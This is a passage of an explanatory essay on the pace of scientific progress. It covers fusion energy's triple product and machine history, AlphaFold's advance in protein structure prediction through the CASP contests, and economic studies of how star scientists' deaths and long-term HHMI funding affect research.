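The nuclei and their electrons together hold 3nT of heat, where T is the temperature in units of energy. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long that much heat takes to leak out, so the plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. It ignites if the alpha heating at least matches this loss:

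¼ n²⟨σv⟩Eα ≥ 3nT/τ

Rearranging gives

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩Eα)

Physicists give T in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million degrees. At 15 keV the reactivity is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, and Eα is 3,500 keV, so nτ must be at least

(12 × 15) / (2.7 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ s/m³

Multiplying this by 15 keV gives just under 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. The product of density, temperature and confinement time, called the triple product, is the usual measure of progress in fusion. Wurzel and Hsu also allow for energy that the plasma radiates as X-rays, and find that the lowest triple product at which a plasma can ignite is 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV.

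A fusion machine can make up for low density with a long confinement time, or the reverse. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, should hold a plasma about 250,000 times thinner than air with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. A laser machine crushes a pellet of fuel to very high density for less than a billionth of a second. In either case, the plasma cannot ignite below 4.3 keV, however well the machine confines it, because it radiates more energy than the alpha particles supply.

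Most experiments fall short of ignition, and physicists describe them by their scientific gain, Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the vessel. At a Q of 1, called breakeven, a power plant would still lose energy, because heating systems waste some of their electricity and turbines turn only about 40 percent of heat into electricity. The engineering gain allows for this. It is the electricity a plant sells divided by the electricity it uses to run the plasma. If the heating systems of a magnetic machine are 70 percent efficient, as Wurzel and Hsu assume, then

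engineering gain = 0.4 × 0.7 × (Q + 1) − 1

The plant has no electricity to sell until Q passes about 2.6. At a Q of 10, it sells about two units of electricity for each one it uses. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant needs a Q of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, which are much less efficient. To make a profit, the plant must also make its own tritium, survive years of neutron damage, run reliably and compete with other sources of power.

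### Fast progress, then a pause

The first decade went badly. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history of the field, describes how Lyman Spitzer of Princeton planned three machines, the last of which would be nearly a prototype power reactor and would run within ten years. Spitzer's theory wrongly treated the particles in a plasma as independent of one another. In the first machine, the plasma reached only half the expected temperature and escaped far sooner than predicted. In 1957 British physicists announced that they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA. They withdrew the claim a few months later because they had misjudged the temperature from a few unusually fast particles.

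Soviet physicists found a better design, the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which external magnets and an electric current through the plasma help to confine it. In 1968 they reported temperatures of 10 million degrees, ten times what Spitzer's largest machine had reached. Western physicists suspected another false alarm, because Soviet instruments were notoriously poor. So the Soviets invited a British team, which confirmed the result in 1969 with a new laser thermometer. By 1972 other countries were building 17 tokamaks.

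Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their compilation of published results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The table shows some of the main magnetic machines.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA (Britain) | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT (United States) | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C (United States) | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
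| JET (Europe) | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR (United States) | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JET (Europe) | 2021 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC (United States) | 2027, projected | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| ITER (international) | 2039, projected | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the triple product rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months, slightly faster than computer chips improved. This progress contradicts the common story that fusion research has failed continuously.

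That comparison shouldn't be given too much weight, according to IFP's history, because technologies that barely work often improve much faster than chips do. The first nuclear fission reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and submarine reactors produced ten million watts twelve years later. Marconi increased the range of radio about 370,000-fold in seven years. But Marconi could draw on decades of research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to work out the physics of hot plasmas as they built their machines. Fusion therefore seems to have progressed quickly for a new science, though slowly for a new product.

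The triple product also makes some machines look closer to ignition than they were. TFTR's record plasma was at 43 keV, where ignition requires more than twice the triple product needed at 15 keV, and its Q was only 0.16. JET reached a Q of 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product, and no tokamak has exceeded that Q since.

Then the records stopped, because nobody built a tokamak that could go much further. JET's physicists did not spend 25 years trying and failing to beat the last one. Their campaigns in 2021 and 2023 aimed at longer pulses and at rehearsing for ITER, though they also produced record amounts of energy from a single experiment, 59 and then 69 megajoules.

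### Ignition with lasers

The next large advance came from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal container, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel.

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
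| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

In August 2021, NIF's fuel heated itself enough to spread the burn for the first time. In December 2022, NIF became the first machine to release more fusion energy than it delivered to its target, which is how the US National Academies define ignition for lasers. NIF is still a long way from being a power plant. If its laser were 10 percent efficient, the 2025 result would return about a fifth of the electricity the laser used.

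Fusion energy per shot rose about 500-fold in under twelve years, while the laser's energy rose by only about a tenth. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the same laser better, for instance with better fuel pellets. Part of the increase reflects the physics of ignition, because once alpha particles begin to heat the fuel, a slightly better implosion can release several times as much energy.

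### The machines of 2026

ITER's builders are now assembling its core. In late November 2026 they lowered the seventh of nine sections, which weighs 1,400 tonnes, into place with about five centimetres to spare on either side, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026). They expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and then weld the ring shut. The work is six months ahead of schedule, but ITER's managers only drew up that schedule in 2024. Under the original 1997 design, ITER would have been complete in 2008.

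The best-funded private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. It is finishing SPARC, a tokamak about the size of existing medium-sized ones but with much stronger magnets. In World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), CFS says it has raised $4 billion in total, about 30 percent of all the money fusion companies have raised. It predicts a Q above 10 for SPARC and plans to supply electricity from a larger plant in the early 2030s. Shankland (2026), who works for CFS, wrote in August in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". No published measurement from SPARC yet supports these predictions.

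Many other companies have chosen designs that may be cheaper to build, but their published results are far behind those of tokamaks. Zap Energy passes a current through a thin column of plasma and reached a triple product of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, about what a French tokamak achieved in 1974. TAE Technologies, which confines its plasma partly with the plasma's own magnetic field, reached 2.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2021, about the level of a Princeton tokamak in 1972. These firms still need to improve their published performance more than a thousandfold. They could do so faster than tokamaks did because they have better computers, electronics and plasma theory.

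### Would more money have been enough?

Fusion researchers often blame the pause on budgets, citing mainly the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan described five levels of effort. At the highest, a demonstration power plant might operate around 1990. The middle level aimed for 1998. At the lowest, research would continue indefinitely and "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The plan estimated the total cost of reaching a demonstration plant at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

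Congress never funded this. Spending $15 billion over the twenty years to 1998 would have averaged $750 million a year. According to IFP's history, American fusion funding peaked at $468.5 million in 1984, when prices were more than 50% higher than in 1978. Funding then stayed below even the planners' lowest level.

The cuts stopped particular machines. Livermore finished a large device called the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, closed it the next day and never ran an experiment on it. Between 1990 and 1996, the government cancelled three proposed successors to TFTR, each more modest than the last. For the 1996 budget, Congress gave the programme 40 percent less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, and told the department to emphasise plasma science. TFTR closed soon afterwards. The United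 States built no larger tokamak in the 1990s mainly because of a lack of money.

Spending $15 billion might not have bought a working power plant by 1998. When the planners wrote, the best tokamak's triple product was still about 900 times too low for ignition. They had to guess how plasmas would behave in machines that did not exist, and they warned that their dates depended heavily on how optimistic one was about the physics.

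TFTR provides a check on the planners' guesses, because the government did pay for it. Construction had begun by 1976, the machine produced its first plasma in 1982, and it set its power record in 1994. Its designers meant it to break even, but its best Q was about 0.28. The middle option allowed 22 years for TFTR, an ignition test reactor, an experimental power reactor and a demonstration plant, and TFTR alone took 18 of those years to reach its peak. More money might have shortened that, and the planners intended some stages to overlap, but 1998 looks far too early for a demonstration plant. Full funding would more plausibly have produced an ignition experiment around 2000, decades ahead of ITER.

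Congress nearly tripled the laser fusion budget between 1995 and 1999, but NIF still opened seven years late and at nearly twice its planned cost. It then took another 13 years to achieve ignition.

Funding depended partly on fusion's own progress, because slow progress made spending harder to justify. Oil prices also fell by almost 70 percent in real terms between 1981 and 1986, which made a new source of energy seem less urgent. The Office of Energy Research (1985) recast fusion as basic and applied research that might provide a "future energy option". The United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion work in 1976, so American cuts alone cannot explain why Europe and Japan did not build a larger machine of their own.

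### Waiting for the next machine

Fusion physicists needed new machines because no amount of study on the old ones could show how a tokamak plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself. A power plant would run on such a plasma, called a burning plasma, which gets more than half its heat from alpha particles. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so they provide more heat than external sources only when Q passes 5. In JET's best experiment, they supplied about 11 percent of the heat.

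Extrapolating from plasmas without tritium is an imperfect substitute for experiments with it. In 1992 JET's physicists calculated that one such plasma would have reached a Q of 1.14 with tritium under the same conditions. Their best tritium experiments, five years later, reached 0.63. The plasmas differed, so this was not a clean test of the calculation, but it suggests why funders and physicists wanted a real demonstration.

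Each step up in size took a long time. Physicists had learned in the 1970s that larger tokamaks hold heat for longer, with confinement time rising about fourfold when the radius doubles. They therefore pursued bigger and more expensive machines, and the world could afford fewer of them. There were about 70 tokamaks by the early 1980s, but the next big step was a single machine, ITER.

Validation was also slow in the early years because physicists could not trust their temperature measurements. This problem caused both ZETA's false result and the doubts about T-3. The British laser method solved it and required only an instrument and a trip to Moscow. Within three years, laboratories around the world had changed the direction of their research. As in drug research, a better test could help progress more than many extra experiments.

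### One design and one large project

Some critics blame institutions for relying too heavily on the tokamak. In the 1970s Robert Hirsch, who ran the American programme, cancelled several projects that were making little progress and put the money into large machines. In 1985 he argued that the tokamak was probably an impractical design for a power plant. By then budgets were falling, and alternatives to the tokamak were among the first projects cut.

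The evidence doesn't show whether this was a mistake. Tokamaks received most of the money partly because they performed best, which left the alternatives less chance to catch up. Later results from the stellarator, Spitzer's original design, suggest that at least one alternative deserved longer support. In 2017 the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X reached a triple product of 6.2 × 10¹⁹, several thousand times what T-3 had achieved. But tokamaks had passed that level by 1984, so it isn't clear that more funding for stellarators would have led to a power plant sooner.

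ITER is a clearer case of institutional delay. It began as a diplomatic gesture between the Soviet Union and the West in the mid-1980s. The designers finished their first design in 1997, Japan asked for a three-year delay, and the United States left in 1998. The remaining members then chose a smaller machine that would not ignite, at an estimated cost of $5 billion. The United States returned in 2003, construction began in 2006, and the official cost has since reached $22 billion. The members also divide the manufacturing among themselves, and European companies finished their last section of the vacuum vessel only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

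CFS has nearly finished SPARC eight years after the company's founding. SPARC is much smaller than ITER, and its designers could use a magnet material that was not ready when ITER's members settled on their design, so comparing the two projects unfairly makes ITER look badly run.

### Could abler physicists have shortened the path?

Fusion research never lacked famous talent. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm, who proposed the tokamak, later won Nobel Prizes, Sakharov for peace and Tamm for physics. But theory often failed. Harold Furth, a plasma physicist, recalled that when colleagues designed machines from calculations, "they turned them on and they didn't work worth a damn". Soviet physicists improved the tokamak largely by trial and error, without knowing why it worked.

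Two of the most useful later discoveries were accidents. In 1982 German researchers found H-mode, a state in which a plasma holds its heat much better. Four years later TFTR's confinement time doubled after an unusually thorough cleaning of the vessel. A much better theorist might have predicted either, but turbulent plasma is very hard to calculate by hand, and physicists did not yet have computers fast enough to simulate it well.

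Better judgement could have saved time in some places. Sakharov and Tamm conceived the tokamak in the early 1950s, but for about a decade no country outside the Soviet Union pursued it, because most physicists thought it too cumbersome. If those physicists had seen its promise at once, they might have gained up to ten years. It may be unreasonable to expect that of them, since even the Soviets had no convincing results until 1968.

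In fusion, a good idea sometimes came long before anyone could make it work. Around 1960, John Nuckolls of Livermore calculated that a tiny pellet of fuel would ignite if compressed enough. Lasers appeared almost immediately, and Nuckolls proposed using them in 1961. His idea was necessary, but ignition still took another 61 years, a succession of larger lasers and a great many failed shots.

SPARC's magnets are the best example of ingenuity shortening the path. A stronger magnetic field can hold a denser plasma, so a small machine can do the work of a large one. SPARC's designers expect four times ITER's density and about a fifth of its confinement time, which would give a similar triple product. Their magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which carry large currents without resistance in very strong fields. Shankland reports that outside experts who reviewed the early plans doubted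 the magnets more than the plasma physics. CFS therefore built and tested one large magnet in 2021, before committing to the whole machine, and raised $1.8 billion soon afterwards.

As optimists about ability would predict, clever engineers found a cheaper way to run the decisive experiment instead of waiting for ITER. But they relied on a material that physicists outside fusion had discovered in 1986 and that manufacturers took many more years to turn into usable tape. Even abler fusion physicists could not have built such a magnet in 1980.

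Ability seems to help most when a capable machine already exists. NIF's scientists could try a design, see what went wrong and try again, and they improved the result 500-fold. JET was too small to ignite, so no amount of skill would have given its scientists a burning plasma. If SPARC passes a Q of 5 within a few years of starting, that will be strong evidence that tokamak physicists already knew enough and mainly lacked a machine. If its plasma behaves in ways nobody predicted, gaps in their understanding would probably have delayed fusion even with the budgets of the 1976 plan.

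## Protein structure prediction before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which strongly influences how it works. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so from the 1970s researchers tried to calculate the shape from the sequence. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes so accurately that the organisers of the field's main contest declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

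Protein researchers could test their ideas on a computer, against thousands of structures that other scientists had already measured, while fusion physicists had to build a new machine to test their most important ideas. In a field where ideas are this easy to test, better researchers or better organisation should make a visible difference.

### A blind contest

Every two years since 1994, researchers have compared their methods in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that have solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before they publish the structure. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the measured structure. The hardest targets do not detectably resemble any protein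 of known structure, so entrants cannot use a related protein as a template.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.) A prediction with percentages of 50, 80, 90 and 100 scores 80.

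Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built a rival program, gives a rough guide to these scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random guess scores about 20. A prediction with roughly the right overall shape scores about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape scores about 70. Above 90, the small details are also right, and above 95, the prediction is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

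Assessors in the first CASP contests mainly asked whether the methods were of any use, the organisers recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). Predictions for moderately hard proteins improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while difficult proteins remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi describes about ten years of almost no progress on the hardest targets before 2012.

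| Year | Predictions | GDT |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hard targets, best group | about 40 |
| 2018 | Hard targets, first AlphaFold | about 58 |
| 2020 | Hardest targets, best group other than DeepMind | below 60 |
| 2020 | Hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 | usually above 80 |
| 2020 | All targets, AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 (median) |
| 2024 | All targets, best prediction of each | above 90 (median) |

The figures for 2016 and 2018 are approximate and come from a blogger's summary of AlQuraishi's analysis, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018). The targets also change from one contest to the next. The organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests, so easy targets do not explain that year's result.

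The assessors did not know at first which group had made the extraordinary predictions of 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* quotes one assessor, Nick Grishin, as saying that the group was "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". For one membrane protein, AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 80 and the next best scored about 55.

### What ended the stagnation

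Before about 2010, researchers predicted a protein's structure in two main ways. If the structure of a related protein was known, they could start from that, which worked well. Otherwise, they could try to work out from physics and chemistry how it would fold, but this rarely produced an accurate structure for a difficult protein.

Progress came from studying how proteins evolve. If two amino acids that are far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may cause the protein to work badly until another mutation makes the other smaller. Positions that tend to change together across many related proteins are therefore likely to be close together in space. Researchers tried to use this clue in the 1990s, but their statistical models were too simple. Better models appeared from about 2011.

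These co-evolution methods needed many related sequences for each protein. Most of the hard targets in the 2014 contest had few, so scores rose only slightly until 2016. Around then, Jinbo Xu's group began using a deep neural network to interpret all pairs of positions together. Even methods that had not changed since 2016 did better in 2018, and AlQuraishi suspects this was because the sequence databases had grown.

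Most programs predicted only whether two amino acids touched. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, went further and predicted how likely they were to be at each of many distances. It then bent the chain until it fitted those probabilities as well as possible. DeepMind's researchers had first tried more complicated ways of folding the chain, but found halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

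### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms and lining them up position by position. It also looks for known structures of related proteins to use as rough templates, although it often does well without them.

A part of the network called the Evoformer then repeatedly revises two tables, each based on the other. One contains the aligned sequences, and the other contains the network's current estimate of how each pair of positions is related in space. For example, if the network estimates from the sequences that positions 20 and 75 touch, that estimate affects which sequences it gives weight to in the next step. Earlier programs reduced the sequences to a table of paired changes before passing them to the network, and so lost any pattern involving three or more positions.

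Another part, the structure module, turns these estimates into a three-dimensional model by moving each amino acid into place. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that the program then feeds the result back in as a new input and repeats the process three times in all.

DeepMind trained the whole network end to end, so errors in the final structure led to adjustments in every part of it. In earlier systems, researchers trained a network to predict distances and used a separate program to build the structure. The predicted distances could contradict one another. For example, the network could place A 3 ångströms from B and B 3 ångströms from C, but A 20 ångströms from C, which is impossible. Training did little to prevent such mistakes because the network never had to produce a structure.

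### What DeepMind inherited

The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive to which laboratories have contributed since 1971. It held roughly 170,000 structures in 2020. Its American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, which puts the cost of replacing the 2020 archive at about $17 billion. Governments paid for much of the original work, including a large programme to measure structures systematically, which AlQuraishi thinks helped prepare the way for AlphaFold.

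DeepMind could also use huge public databases of sequences and the fair scoring methods that a prediction contest had developed over 26 years. Google supplied the computing power, about 128 of its specialised chips running for several weeks to train AlphaFold 2. That was a lot for a university laboratory but not unusual for a problem of this kind.

Many of the ideas were also public. Xu had predicted distances at about the same time as DeepMind, apparently independently. AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham had each built a program trained end to end, but neither was competitive, partly because the programs used much less information about related sequences. DeepMind's contribution was to let the network work directly on the sequences, to combine this with end-to-end training and repeated refinement, and to make the complicated system work.

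### Was data or method missing?

The size of the archive alone does not seem to explain AlphaFold 2's lead in 2020, since all the leading groups could use the same data. Other groups did improve, but AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The archive also grew only modestly between 2018 and 2020, while DeepMind's scores rose sharply. AlQuraishi had pointed out in 2018 that new structures were not arriving at an increasing rate, so the field could not just wait for more.

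OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 that AlQuraishi's group helped lead, allowed a more direct test. Its developers first trained it on the full data. *OpenProteinSet* reports an average GDT of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold separately) from the 2022 contest. The difference is well within the margin of error, so once DeepMind had published the method, other people could get the same results from public data.

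The full training set contained about 132,000 different protein chains, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The OpenFold team also retrained the network on random samples of these chains. With about 10,000 chains, less than 8 percent of the total, the network was nearly as accurate as with the full set. Accuracy fell only gradually with smaller samples, down to 1,000 chains.

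The experiment makes it unlikely that progress depended on the last few tens of thousands of structures. It does not show that someone could have built AlphaFold 2 in about 2000, when the Protein Data Bank already had 10,000 entries. The first 10,000 structures that laboratories happened to measure were less varied than a random sample of today's, and the small training runs still used modern sequence databases. Computers were also far slower in 2000. DeepMind designed the network with the full archive available, and might not have found the design with a tenth of it.

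Too little data does seem to stop progress. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but laboratories have measured far fewer of these than of protein shapes. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. In that year's CASP, deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of data, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. DeepMind's next version, AlphaFold 3, did worse on RNA than the best academic group, so the company's talent and organisation did not make up for the missing data.

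Much more capable AI still depends on these records. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well within a fixed time when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply without the databases.

### Why an outside company succeeded

The 2020 advance therefore came mostly from a new method, but that doesn't explain why DeepMind found it first. In 2018 its team of about ten people, mostly machine learning specialists, beat an academic field of perhaps a few hundred researchers. AlQuraishi called this an indictment of academic science. It is also good evidence that the number of researchers was not what limited progress.

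In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi attributes the success mainly to the people involved and says a different team, even at DeepMind, would probably have had a different outcome. He ranks organisation second. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work, stayed in the same job for years and shared a single goal. The method summary they submitted to the contest lists 18 joint first authors. University laboratories rely on students and junior researchers who soon leave and who need papers that show their individual achievements. Few of these laboratories can pay for professional software engineers.

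CASP may have slowed the academics down. Groups tended to keep their discoveries secret until each contest ended, so ideas spread about once every two years. In 2018, Xu's group had the better distance predictions and Yang Zhang's group had the better program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thinks combining the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Researchers at DeepMind could presumably share such advances with each other as soon as they made them.

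This explanation fits the first AlphaFold, in 2018, better than AlphaFold 2, in 2020. AlQuraishi estimated that the first version was about one contest ahead of the rest of the field, so better sharing among universities might have closed the gap. AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, which suggests that DeepMind reached them most of a decade early. That forecast may have been too pessimistic, since AlQuraishi now thinks the problem was easier in some ways than researchers had believed.

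DeepMind's researchers came from another field, but in 2018 they too began with the usual complicated folding methods. They abandoned these after trying something simpler, and AlQuraishi doubts that they would have found their final design without the staff and computing power to try many designs quickly. The effect of their ability is therefore hard to separate from that of their resources. A fairer test would be to give the same people an ordinary university budget, or to give a typical academic group DeepMind's money and organisation, but nobody has run either experiment.

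Drug companies show that money alone was not enough to advance structure prediction. They employed hundreds of thousands of people, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. Yet AlQuraishi found that they had spent almost nothing on prediction methods. They may have neglected these methods for the same reason that they neglect better disease models.

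AlQuraishi's account deserves weight because he is a specialist who had reason to play down AlphaFold 2, which made his own research partly obsolete. But it is one person's judgement, written soon after each contest. Success is also easy to explain afterwards. If a university group had won, observers might have credited academic freedom.

The problem also suited DeepMind unusually well. CASP co-founder John Moult says in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) that the company chose it because success would be obvious to everyone, including DeepMind itself. The team could score each new design against known structures without running new laboratory experiments. In the two-input model described earlier, V was already large because laboratories had spent fifty years doing the slow part of the work, so more good thinking could raise output a great deal. AlQuraishi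 warns that DeepMind's approach is good for answering questions but not for deciding which ones to ask, which he sees as the interesting part of most of biology.

### What is still hard

The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, run by Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, now offers more than 260 million predictions. Predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. In the 2024 contest, entrants found the right overall fold for every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, and for most proteins any remaining difference between prediction and experiment is probably no larger than the experimental uncertainty. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Randolph reported in August 2026, and some of its members have left the company.

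Most proteins work together with other molecules, and predictions of these complexes are less reliable. They improved enormously in 2022 but only slightly in 2024. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* attributes the lower accuracy to a missing co-evolutionary signal, since an antibody and a virus have not evolved together over millions of years as two parts of the same organism have. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, and still did badly on three of eight such complexes.

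Many proteins also change shape as they work. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's network, retrained without proteins' alternative shapes, predicted 57 percent of those shapes correctly. It handled small and moderate changes but did poorly on large ones. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used the retrained network to study proteins that can switch between two quite different folds. It consistently failed on those whose second fold was missing from its training data, which suggests that the original AlphaFold 2 had memorised some of the folds it predicted correctly. How a chain moves into its final shape, the question that gave the "protein folding problem" its name, also remains open.

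CASP (2026) built its latest contest around these weak areas, including immune complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with few known relatives. The organisers planned to post the results on CASP's website a day before its conference in Rome, around the end of November. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the most promising result. The rankings don't show how closely any team's predictions matched the measured structures.

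Predicting where a molecule binds to a protein is only a start for drug research. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules with a median error of just over 1 ångström, an accuracy that Kryshtafovych and colleagues think would satisfy a working chemist about half the time. These were fairly easy cases, because the proteins were well-known drug targets. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. The best ranking put about 71 percent of pairs in the right order (a Kendall's τ of 0.42), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Entrants did no better when the organisers gave them the measured structures and let them try again.

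Even if a company could predict binding perfectly, it still would not know whether blocking a particular protein helps patients, or what else the drug does in the body. AlQuraishi expected AlphaFold 2 to have little short-term effect on drug discovery because most of the cost comes later, when companies test candidates in animals and people.

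## Studies of funding rules and established scientists

AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind beat the universities partly because its researchers were better organised, but DeepMind also had different people and more money. Economists have tried to separate such causes by studying what happens when a field loses a leader or when a funder treats some scientists differently from others. Most of this evidence comes from academic biomedicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the research and keeps detailed records.

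### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die rather than change their minds. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They listed 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession in the United States, and studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

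To define each scientist's fields, the researchers took the papers the scientist had led in the last five years of life and used a search tool to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. Each original paper and the papers similar to it counted as one subfield, which usually had a few dozen papers by the time of the death. The researchers compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 subfields around papers by elite scientists who had not died. Each comparison paper had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its lead scientist was within five years of the same age. Before the deaths, the two groups had been growing and shrinking at similar rates.

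After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, too little to distinguish confidently from no change. The additional papers were unusually well cited.

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
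|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had previously published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from outside the subfield. Judging by the disruption index, they did not usually overturn what the star had found.

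Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. Outsiders' papers rose by 13 percent in subfields that lost one of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4 percent in the others. Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out by rejecting their grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel, and another three edited journals.

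Some subfields stayed closed to outsiders even after losing a very prominent star. Outsiders' papers rose by 22 percent where the existing research was varied, but by only 7 percent where it was tightly focused. They did not rise where more of the star's former co-authors had served on NIH panels. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because several of the differences are within the margin of error and closed subfields may differ from open ones in other ways.

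The deaths changed what people worked on more than how much they produced. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. The pattern also does not quite match Planck's remark, which was about an ageing generation, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect for older stars was small and uncertain.

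Established scientists also train people, supply ideas and set standards, so a star can help nearby colleagues while discouraging people outside the group. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), an earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent after a star's death and did not recover. Waldinger found that German science departments also suffered badly when they lost their stars.

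Control by a few leaders may even be useful in a new field, because it helps researchers agree on methods and build on each other's results. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage people to take the risk of starting one. For these reasons Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. They also warn against applying their results to sciences that depend on expensive shared equipment, where the people who control access may favour insiders more strongly.

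### Funding people for longer

The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, funds a specified project for three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, instead chooses scientists and lets them decide what to study. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time and was lenient at the first review. Scientists who lost their appointment received reduced funding for another two years while they looked for other money.

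In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on ordinary NIH funding. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading because HHMI tries to pick the scientists who will do best, and some of their later success would have come without its help.

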